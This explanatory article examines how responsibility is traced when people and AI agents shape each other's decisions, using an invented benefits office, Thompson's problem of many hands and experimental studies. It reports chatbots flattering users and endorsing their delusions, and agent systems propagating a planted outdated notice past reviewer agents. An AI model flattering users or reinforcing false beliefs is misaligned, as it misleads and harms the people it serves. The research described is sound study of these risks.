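# Tracing responsibility through feedback loops of humans and AI agents

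## What a human–AI loop is and what being responsible means

Responsibility in human–AI loops is a subject in ethics, law and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns harms that arise when people and AI systems repeatedly influence each other's decisions, so that neither side's conduct can be fully understood without the other's. This can happen at a bank whose staff use a scoring system to help them approve loans, or at a government office that pays benefits.

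People usually deal with a harm by finding the decision that led to it and asking whoever made that decision to explain it or compensate for the harm. This works well enough when one person alone made the decision. In a human–AI loop, a person's decision is partly a response to a machine whose behaviour partly results from that person's earlier decisions. Going further back does not obviously help, because those earlier decisions were also partly responses to the machine.

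### Agents, chains and loops

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent that handles benefit claims might open a file, look up the claimant's earnings in a second database, compare them with the rules and write a recommendation, without a person choosing each step.

The term has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading AI companies define it differently. OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises a language model directing its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a wider definition, which covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents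 that pursue complex objectives over long periods. All these definitions could include the benefits agent.

A workflow is the ordered set of steps by which an organisation completes a piece of work, whoever or whatever performs them. A mixed loop is a workflow in which a person's decisions affect an AI agent's later behaviour and the agent's behaviour affects that person's later decisions. A round trip is one full passage of influence from person to agent and back. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) express the idea mathematically by treating people and AI agents as points in a network of directed interactions and looking for a closed path that includes at least one of each.

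Engineers also use "loop" for a process inside the agent. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an "agentic loop" as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent may repeat that cycle many times on a single claim without involving a person, so an agentic loop is not by itself a mixed loop.

The usual alternative to a mixed loop is a one-way chain, in which the agent proposes, a person decides, and the process ends. Many arrangements called "human in the loop" are chains. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase with its use in control engineering, where sensors send information one way and instructions travel back to the machine, forming a path that returns to where it began. They argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path. They say information comes in from many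 places, but the outcome does not routinely go back to them.

They allow one exception, for systems that learn from human feedback while people use them, but they judge these to be nowhere near deployment in high-stakes settings. Loops can also close in less formal ways, so mixed loops need not be rare where they could do most harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a useful test for a feedback loop through the model, which is whether a decision changes the data the model later trains on. A caseworker's mistakes can reach the agent through training if the caseworker's own decisions become the training data, but not if auditors establish the correct answer on every claim and only their answers are used.

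A feedback loop can run without retraining. An agent can keep past cases as examples and consult them when a similar case comes up, which changes its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. The experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) isolated a loop of roughly this kind. Recommendations accumulated and influenced later choices, with no change to the models' weights (the numbers that training sets). The participants were all language models, so the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

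Removing machine-written text from the training examples doesn't help much either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes this point about society at large. Models learn from human data, people consult the models when they make decisions, and those decisions enter the next round of data as human behaviour. Filtering out synthetic text cannot make that behaviour independent of the models again. The same would hold in a single office, where a caseworker's decision would be recorded as a human decision however much the agent's recommendations influenced it.

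### An invented example: the benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an agent reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker reviews the file and the recommendation, then decides. The office stores these decisions as examples, and the agent's later recommendations follow their pattern.

A manager worried about overpayments asked for stricter checks. The caseworker began to refuse a few more of the doubtful claims, such as those with a missing payslip. These refusals became examples for the agent, which then recommended refusal a little more often for similar claims. After some months of these recommendations, the caseworker came to see refusing a claim over a missing payslip as normal. Some of the people refused were entitled to the money, so wrongful refusals rose even though nobody in the office had chosen that.

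When a claimant appeals, everyone involved can say something true in their own defense. The caseworker can point to the agent's recommendation and the manager's request. The manager can say the request was for stricter checks, not for refusing people who qualify. Whoever maintains the agent can show that its recommendations match the caseworker's past decisions.

This is a mixed loop because the caseworker and the agent influence each other, and removing either path of influence leaves a chain. If the office froze the store of examples on the first day, the caseworker might still come to rely on the agent's recommendations, but those recommendations would no longer change in response. If the caseworker never saw the recommendations, the agent would keep learning the caseworker's habits but would not reinforce them.

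People and AI already work side by side on tasks like this in real offices. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, July 2026) reported assurances from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that AI would not replace its human processors. Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some of the department's employees report getting incorrect information from claims-processing technologies. Such an arrangement becomes a mixed loop only if the processors' decisions later change what the technology produces.

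AI agents are spreading, mostly in big companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) describe a McKinsey survey in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. It is less clear how much companies let agents do unsupervised. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reports on a survey of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 per cent said that they already let some changes to live software through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer. Both surveys measure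 the use of agents, not the number of loops that include both humans and agents, which is probably smaller and which no one appears to have estimated well.

### Five senses of "responsible"

If the claimant's lawyer asks who is responsible for the wrongful refusal, there are several answers, because "responsible" has several senses. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, list role, causal, moral and capacity responsibility, along with liability. Capacity, roughly the ability to understand and direct one's own conduct, is mainly a precondition for blame. "Moral responsibility" is often used for both deserving blame and owing an explanation, and it helps to separate the two when analyzing a loop.

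Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. It carries no moral judgement, so even a storm can have it. In the invented office, the caseworker, the manager and the agent all have it.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. The caseworker must decide each claim correctly, and the manager must monitor the office's decisions as a whole. Douer and Meyer stress that a list of duties does not show whose conduct actually produced an outcome. A person can have a duty without having influenced the outcome, and someone with no duty can have influenced it a great deal.

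Blameworthiness means deserving blame for the outcome, which normally requires control and knowledge. Answerability means owing those affected an account of one's part in the outcome, whether or not one is to blame.

A person can owe an account of a judgement without being able to give one. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, illustrates this with academic peer review. A reviewer who takes a criticism from a language model, checks it against the paper and agrees with it can defend it as their own. A reviewer who submits a model's objections without being able to evaluate them is still formally responsible for the review but cannot explain it. Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgements that somebody must understand, endorse and defend, and decide who has to correct them when they turn out wrong. The caseworker who can say only that claims like this one are normally refused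 is close to the second reviewer, and owes the claimant a better answer.

Legal liability means that a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. Douer and Meyer explain that criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil case generally requires only that the claimed cause be more probable than the alternative. The traditional civil rule awards full damages or none. Some legal systems instead use comparative responsibility, which divides the damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions. An employer can also be liable for what its staff did in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

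Someone can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the manager who asked for stricter checks has retired. The successor had no part in the earlier refusals and deserves no blame for them, but now has a duty as manager to correct them, and a claimant can fairly ask the successor to explain how they happened. The retired manager helped cause the refusals and may be to blame for them, but no longer has the authority to reopen files. The office may have to pay the claimant regardless of what anyone concludes about either manager.

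Douer and Meyer open with a real case of the same kind. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised dealing. The trader was mainly at fault, but an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. All three plainly had role responsibility. It is harder to say whether they also deserved blame. That depends partly on how often such systems raise false alarms, and Douer and Meyer note that false alarms are very common in fraud detection.

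### The conditions for blame, and where a loop strains them

Blame has the most demanding conditions of the five senses of responsibility. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, take three conditions from ordinary moral thinking. The person must be a moral agent, able to act intentionally and to tell right from wrong, so we do not blame a sleepwalker for damage they cause. The person must have causally contributed to the outcome. The person must also have had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing, so a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking their life is not responsible for it.

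Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition requires only that a person had a reasonable alternative action that would have made their own conduct less likely to contribute to the outcome. The person need not have been able to prevent the outcome. Braham and van Hees also assume that everyone involved has the relevant knowledge, but for most purposes knowledge is better treated as a separate condition. Control is the other condition usually added. Douer and Meyer hold that people need some control over a system and its results before they bear even causal responsibility for them. With these two additions there are five conditions, and a loop affects some of them more than others.

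Agency is the least affected condition. The caseworker can still plan, deliberate and tell a fair decision from an unfair one. Whether an AI agent could ever meet this condition is a separate dispute. Everybody in the invented office also made a causal contribution, but the contributions are hard to tell apart because part of what the caseworker did was an effect of what the agent did, and vice versa.

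The loop weakens knowledge much more. People notice a mistake by comparing it with what they consider normal, and in the office that standard has shifted along with the mistakes, so each refusal looks like the ones before it. The agent's recommendation seems like a second opinion, but it is partly based on the caseworker's own past decisions. The manager, who is less involved in individual cases, might see the refusal rate rising but would expect some increase after asking for stricter checks. In a chain with fixed examples, the recommendations would not shift, and a caseworker whose decisions were drifting could in principle notice the difference. The ignorance does not necessarily excuse anyone, since people can be at fault for failing to find out what they should have known.

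The caseworker and the manager each control one step, but perhaps nobody controls the whole loop. The caseworker controls the decision on a given claim but not how the agent will use it. The manager controls the instructions, but their effects pass through both the agent and the caseworker before they reach a claimant.

That leaves the chance to act otherwise. The caseworker could have gone against the recommendation on any given claim without facing anything like the teller's danger. But suppose that doing so meant writing a justification while a long queue of files waited and a manager had asked for strictness. People will disagree about whether this burden makes the alternative unreasonable. Braham and van Hees set this difficulty aside in their formal work by assuming that every available alternative is reasonable. The manager had an easier option, at least early on, which was to have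 somebody who had not seen the recommendations recheck a sample of refusals. How much the failure to do this counts against the manager depends on whether there was any reason, at the time, to expect that a request for stricter checks would keep affecting decisions after everyone had stopped thinking about it.

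## How small influences grow in a loop

How much a small change, such as the manager's request, grows in a mixed loop depends on how its influence returns to the person who made it and how much of that influence is left by then.

### The routes back

The shortest loop is a single conversation, where a chatbot bases its reply partly on what the user has typed, and the reply affects what the user types next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines this in the chat logs of people who developed false beliefs, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages, and the people did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the person. This is good evidence of a loop in these conversations, but the logs come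 only from people who developed false beliefs, so they cannot show how common such loops are.

Flattery probably helps to drive delusional spirals. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about blaming users for believing this. Its simulated user weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires and can still spiral into a false belief when the chatbot tends to agree. The problem persisted when the researchers restricted the chatbot to true statements, and when they told the simulated user that the chatbot might be flattering it.

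An agent with a memory can carry influence from one task to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a wrong record as an example, makes a similar mistake, and then stores the result as a new record. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an error propagates when an old mistake affects what the agent does, and reproduces when the agent writes that influence into a new memory. Once an error has reproduced, deleting the original record may no longer remove it, and anyone tracing a bad recommendation back through the memory may find only the copy.

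Small influences can also grow through retraining, though more slowly. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) considers a healthcare company that trains a model on its doctors' diagnoses, gives the doctors the model's predictions, and then trains the next model on the diagnoses that result. Checking each diagnosis independently would cost too much, so the company treats the doctors' answers as correct and judges the model by how often it agrees with them. As a result, the company cannot tell whether the doctors and the model are getting better or worse together.

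A decision can also affect later decisions by changing something other than the model. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. In a sampling loop, it changes who turns up next, for example because refused claimants stop applying. In an individual loop, it changes the people themselves. In a feature loop, it changes only what their files record about them, such as an earlier refusal. In an outcome loop, it changes the result the system is meant to predict, as when a lender makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower more interest. In a model loop, it changes the data the model later learns from, as in the invented benefits office.

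None of these five loops passes through the decision-maker's judgement, which is half of the loop in the invented office. Pagan and colleagues checked their list against 24 papers, many of them about fairness, and say that others can extend it. The list would need extending to cover an organisation's changing norms. Once staff in the invented office see refusing an application over a missing payslip as routine, new caseworkers learn to do the same from colleagues and old files, and the manager compares this year's refusal rate with last year's. Wiping the agent's memory would not help for long, because the staff would soon refill it with similar decisions.

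### The office in numbers

Suppose the manager's request, by itself, makes the caseworker in the invented office wrongly refuse one more in every hundred claims from people entitled to the money. Let *h* be the total rise in the caseworker's wrongful refusals, in percentage points, and *a* the rise in the agent's wrongful recommendations to refuse. The caseworker adopts 0.8 of any rise in the agent's recommendations, and the agent adopts 0.9 of any rise in the caseworker's refusals:

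*h* = 1 + 0.8*a*

*a* = 0.9*h*

A change in the caseworker's decisions therefore comes back at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its original size. This is the loop gain, the fraction of a change that survives one round trip. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *h* = 1 + 0.72*h*, so *h* settles at 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57 points. It takes a while to get there:

| Round trips completed | Caseworker's extra wrongful refusals (points) | Agent's shift in response (points) |
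|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 2.35 |
| Settled | 3.57 | 3.21 |

Each round trip adds 0.72 times what the previous one added, so the total grows more and more slowly and levels off at 3.57 points. The manager gives only one instruction, which stays in force throughout, yet 2.57 of those points come from the loop. The calculation does not determine how to divide the total among the manager, the caseworker and the agent, because the 2.57 points would disappear if either the caseworker or the agent stopped responding to the other.

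When the gain is near 1, a small increase in it raises the total sharply. If the caseworker and the agent each adopted 0.95 of the other's shift, the gain would be about 0.90 and wrongful refusals would settle at just over 10 points, nearly three times the earlier total. But after one round trip the two offices would differ little, at 1.72 and 1.90 points. A manager who checked the figures early could easily fail to tell which office this was, which affects what the manager could reasonably have foreseen.

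At a gain of exactly 1, every round trip adds another full point, so the total never settles. Above 1, each addition is larger than the last. With a gain of 1.1, the total goes from 1 to 2.1, then 3.31, then 4.64. The growth would have to stop once the office was refusing every claim, and somebody would probably notice well before then.

The harm to claimants would also continue for a time after the request was withdrawn. With the gain at 0.72, the extra refusals would fall from 3.57 points to 2.57 after one round trip, then to 1.85 and 1.33. They would drop below the one point that the manager originally caused only after the fourth round trip.

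Real influence may not be linear, although these equations assume it is. People may stop listening when they get too many recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates a judge who becomes less responsive after seeing too many positive recommendations. In a loop with such a judge, the gain would fall as the number of positive recommendations increased. The researchers assumed this behaviour and did not measure it in real courts.

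Influence can also be weak at first, strong in the middle and weak again at the end. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in simulated groups of AI agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Each group typically had 50 copies of one language model, which took turns choosing between two opinions after seeing the others' current opinions. Let *m* be the lead of one opinion over the other, from −1 to 1. The group settles where *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *b*)], where tanh is an S-shaped curve, β is the strength of conformity and *b* is the model's own leaning. If the model has no leaning and the group starts evenly split, β acts as the loop gain. When β is above 1, a small lead grows until the curve flattens near unanimity and the growth stops.

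Such a group can keep an opinion after the influence that produced it is gone. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. On one question, the group kept the new opinion even though no agent had memory of earlier rounds. On another, about renewable energy, the group returned to its old view even after exposure to 225 such agents. If the benefits office behaved as the group did on the first question, withdrawing the manager's request would not undo its effect, and an investigator who looked only at current instructions would find nothing wrong.

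### People who learn from a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence about real people, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

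A new group of 50 people then did the same task with the model. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. When the model disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also shifted. When working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the model, the average was 56.3 per cent, and it reached 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. They had learned the model's bias as well as deferring to it on individual trials.

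Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in the model's place. The people who learned from the first group's answers did not amplify the bias significantly, and participants who then saw these learners' answers picked up no measurable bias. Both the model's more biased answers and people's beliefs about AI contributed to the difference. Participants who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person became biased more slowly, reaching 55.3 per cent by the last block. Participants who saw human answers labelled as AI reached 54.6 per cent.

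The model amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The random answers had no other pattern to learn, so the model could best match the data by always giving the slightly more common answer. This suggests that an agent in a benefits office would be most likely to exaggerate a caseworker's bias on doubtful claims, where the caseworker's decisions are least consistent.

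Participants were bad at noticing the influence. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, and worked in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The biased one overestimated by about 25 points on average. People's own estimates rose by about 2 points when they worked with it, and by more in a longer follow-up. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. A caseworker who sincerely denies following the agent may therefore be wrong.

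The effect also appeared with a widely used AI product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift in this way.

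In the faces experiment, a human bias of about 3 points led, through the model, to an average shift of about 6 points in new people. If treated as a loop gain, that ratio would be about 2, well above the level at which errors keep growing. But the influence passed through the loop only once, because nobody trained a second model on the later group's answers. The amplification would also have to weaken eventually, since a model that always answers "more sad" cannot become more biased. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts once people stop using the AI.

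Tests of remedies have a similar limitation. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without considering updates to the model. They screened 347 papers themselves and found only 24 that tested a remedy in a loop with model updates. They note that some remedies work at first but fail in simulations of many rounds.

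### Cascades among models and drift between them

Experiments with many rounds are cheaper when all the participants are language models. The song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* used 13 models and 168,480 simulated agents. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some groups could see how many recommendations each song already had. For all 13 models, when the counts were visible and the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did.

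The researchers compared the results with data from Music Lab, an older experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. With visible counts but no ranking, the models' recommendations differed from independent judgement about nine times as much as the people's downloads did. With ranking, they differed about four times as much. These ratios are only a rough guide because the people listened to music while the models read lyrics. Models that reason before answering generally differed less, and one of them, GPT-5, came close to the human figure when the songs were ranked.

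Adding a reviewer does not necessarily stop a cascade. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six systems of cooperating agents, planting one plausible but outdated notice in a single agent's instructions in each. In five of the systems, every agent adopted the error, including in systems where an agent's job was to check the others' work. This too was a simulation, and it does not show what a human reviewer would have done.

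User feedback might also make AI models more different from each other. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) suggest that people with different politics may choose different models. Each model could then learn from its own users, and the growing differences between models could sort users further. The evidence for the first step comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

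In the second step, the researchers trained one copy of a model on feedback from simulated users who were 90 per cent Democrats, and another on feedback from simulated users who were 90 per cent Republicans. Depending on the model, the two copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new questions on which the parties disagree. Real audiences are probably much less one-sided.

The complete loop exists only in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. There, small initial differences grew only when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The figures from real people are compatible with either growth or no growth. Nobody has tested whether users would notice and react to the differences this training produces. If they did, models could drift apart politically without any company deciding that they should.

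### Loops that dampen errors

A loop can also shrink an error. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups of people who could see the download counts, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal as the experiment went on. Among the language models, popularity did not consistently move in that direction. People working alone in the faces experiment also corrected themselves, answering "more sad" 56.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 51.9 per cent afterwards.

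Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that began by underestimating how much one group of users liked a certain item. The error shrank almost to zero as the system recorded these users' clicks, which gave it information that did not depend on its earlier estimates. In the invented benefits office, the results of successful appeals could do something similar if somebody added them to the agent's examples.

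Mixing people and AI may help too, although the evidence is thin. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants pass statements about the health risks of red meat around a network and revise them over eight rounds. A network that was half human and half AI ended up less polarised than an all-human or an all-AI one. But the researchers ran the all-human and mixed versions only once each, and a group can agree on something false. In the mixed network, the statements denying the risk disappeared. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found an apparently opposite effect in story-writing, where stories became more diverse over time in mixed networks and less diverse in AI-only ones.

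Sühr and colleagues give the clearest example of people dampening an AI's errors. They asked 1,408 people to pack a knapsack with the most valuable items that fitted a weight limit, and showed some of them suggestions from models of varying quality. People reached 89 per cent of the best possible value with a model that reached 72 per cent, and 93 per cent with a model that reached 92. So a drop of 20 points in the model's performance lowered people's performance by only about 3 points. If each new model exactly matched the people's latest performance, the loop gain would be about 0.16. Sühr and colleagues estimate that this process would settle at around 92 per cent, even if it started with the worst of their models. This is an extrapolation, because no participant worked with a model trained on earlier participants' answers.

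Unlike the caseworker, the participants could see which solution was better, because the screen displayed the total value of their own next to the model's. Some still submitted the worse one. A wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one on the day the caseworker makes it, and the office may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

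## The problem of many hands

Government offices had trouble tracing responsibility long before they had AI agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody. Thompson rejected both because he thought they distort what it means to be responsible.

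### Blaming the top, or everyone

A minister who "takes responsibility" for a scandal may have been unable to prevent it, and punishment would then be unfair. But Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who take responsibility usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people whose decisions mattered. In the invented benefits office, an apology from the head would not stop the agent learning from the same refusals.

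Blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all innocent, whereas ordinary moral judgement distinguishes between them. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's essays on political ethics, lists some distinctions that Thompson wanted to keep. People who fought a policy are less responsible than people who pushed it. Those with more knowledge, resources or access are more responsible than those with less, and officials whose job was to know or to act can be responsible for failing to do so.

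Thompson's alternative is to judge each official personally. He holds officials morally responsible for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He uses the but-for test of causation, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is deliberately weak, and a great many people meet it.

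Deciding who is mainly responsible is a further step, which depends on what others could rightly expect of each person. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) gives the example of an oil company executive who contributed less to a disaster than the managers and workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, that neglect may still be one of the most important causes. Thompson (2004) also points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a correspondingly larger share of the compensation.

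Judgements of responsibility apply to people rather than to the posts they hold. Dobel recounts Thompson's view of Abe Beame, who inherited a fiscal crisis as mayor of New York. Thompson held that Beame did not deserve blame for the measures he had to take to control the crisis, but that he deserved a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that had caused it, because he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director.

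### Three excuses from the benefits office

Suppose the caseworker in the invented office tells the claimant's lawyer that any other caseworker would have refused the claim too. That may well be true, since a colleague would have seen the same recommendation from the agent. Thompson objects that this excuse clears one person by pointing to others who would have been responsible instead. Each of them could say the same, so nobody would be responsible. He therefore relaxes the but-for test. An act still counts as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce that outcome. The feedback loop weakens the excuse further, because this caseworker's past refusals of similar claims are part of why the agent recommended refusal, and that recommendation is part of why a colleague would have refused too.

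The manager might truthfully say that nobody expected this. By Thompson's standard, an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a company rewards fast drilling and a crew skips a safety step. A manager who asks for stricter checks should likewise expect the office to refuse some people who qualify. It is less clear that the manager should have expected the loop to more than triple those refusals, since it was hard to tell from the early figures where the number would settle. So the excuse fails for the refusals that the request alone caused, but has some force for those that the loop added. It will lose that force as competent managers come to know about this kind of drift.

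The caseworker might also claim to have had no choice, given the workload and the manager's request. Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who still makes a decision even though he must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Their responsibility depends on which alternatives were realistic. The caseworker probably could not have written a long justification for every doubtful claim, but could have told the manager that a missing payslip had become a routine reason to refuse. The lack of realistic alternatives would therefore excuse many of the individual refusals, but not the caseworker's silence about the pattern. Dobel adds that Thompson holds people responsible for the routines and precedents they help to set. In this office every decision sets a small precedent because the agent learns from it,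 although the word "precedent" fits less well if the caseworker does not know this.

Describing the outcome more exactly also helps. Thompson notes that it may be impossible to find anyone who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but quite possible to find who failed to take the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, it may be impossible to find anyone who caused a rise in wrongful refusals, but the failure to recheck a sample of refusals after the new instruction is much easier to attribute, because rechecking was the manager's job.

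Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm from a large disaster can exceed what the individuals involved, taken together, can fairly be blamed for. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Mount Erebus air crash as cases that philosophers have discussed in these terms. People were responsible for both, but on the leading theories their combined responsibility does not cover all of the harm. In a feedback loop, even quite minor faults can lead to harm that exceeds the combined responsibility of the people involved.

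### Deciding in advance who will answer

Thompson's later work looks for the remaining responsibility in how organisations are built. Holding the people who built them responsible is not much easier, since a structure usually results from many decisions over many years, and those who knew about a defect often had no power to fix it. He therefore proposes assigning responsibility for preventing future failures. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from structural defects, and the organisation names particular people as overseers to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, it is clear whom to blame for not having fixed it, even when many people contributed to the failure. Thompson admits the irony of addressing a problem of too many hands by involving more people.

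Thompson thinks that looking forward still requires finding out who did what. His main example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose 567-page report deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs said later that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made the recommendations worse. The commission wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", so a reformer cannot tell whose job to redesign. Richard Clarke, the president's counterterrorism adviser, accused the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and others of not taking the threat seriously. He also thought that the new administration had downgraded his office, which had previously given him more direct access to the president. Neglect would call for a different remedy than a badly placed office.

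Overseers should be independent enough to resist pressure and knowledgeable enough to spot patterns before they do damage. Thompson sees a conflict between these requirements, because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. The conflict is probably worse in a mixed loop. The overseer of the benefits office would learn the job from old files and the agent's recommendations, and might come to see the current refusal rate as normal for the same reasons the caseworker did. Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed a model's bias without pressure from a boss or a budget, which suggests that formal independence would not be enough.

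### A gap, or a missing name

Thompson defined the problem as a difficulty in identifying who is responsible, which covers two different situations. In *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands*, van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015) define it more narrowly, as a case where it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of its members responsible for it. They distinguish five moral senses of responsibility, including accountability, blameworthiness and liability, and describe a version of the problem for each. The benefits office might therefore have a problem of many hands for blameworthiness but not for accountability, if everyone can and should explain their part but nobody deserves blame for the whole.

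*The Problem of Many Hands*, a course page from Delft University of Technology, gives a hypothetical case. One person studies a new fire-resistant material, a second designs a firefighters' outfit from it, a third runs the fire brigade and hired the designer, and a fourth cleans the outfits. The material turns out to become carcinogenic in certain circumstances. The case fits the definition if the four could have discovered this by pooling what they knew, but none could reasonably have discovered it alone.

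The problem is different in an office where one of twelve caseworkers secretly backdated files and the system did not log which one. That caseworker meets every condition for blame, but others don't know who it is. Martin van Hees later worked on problems of this second kind in a 2018–19 project described in ISRF's *Professor Martin van Hees*. The project's premise was that particular people are responsible, but others lack the information, or cannot afford the evidence, to identify them. Better records would help in the backdating case, whereas a perfect record in the firefighters' case would show that none of the four people was to blame.

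### Two friends and a hiring committee

Braham and van Hees formalize the first kind of problem so that they can prove results about it. They assume here that agency, one of their three conditions for blame, is met. For another, causal contribution, they use the NESS test, which counts more factors as causes than the but-for test does when several would each have been enough to produce the outcome.

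They measure a person's chance to avoid contributing to an outcome by giving each option open to the person an "avoidance potential". This is the probability, given the person's beliefs about what others will do, that taking the option will not make the person a cause of the outcome. On their account, a person who was a cause is responsible if another option had a higher avoidance potential than the one they took.

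Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, and they cannot contact each other. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Each helped cause the failure to meet, but for each of them both places had an avoidance potential of one half, so neither had a better option. Nobody is responsible for the failure, a situation Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. This result depends entirely on what the friends believed. If the friend who went to the station had thought the other was 70 per cent likely to choose the café, the station would have had an avoidance potential of 0.3 and the café 0.7, and that friend would have been responsible.

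Their other example illustrates fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. An economics department is choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice both work on the theory of voting, while Charlie is a statistical economist. The votes tie three ways, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in Ben's favour. A member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, and could have made hiring a voting theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. That member is responsible for the department's hiring a voting theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

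### Why shared power brings voids or fragments

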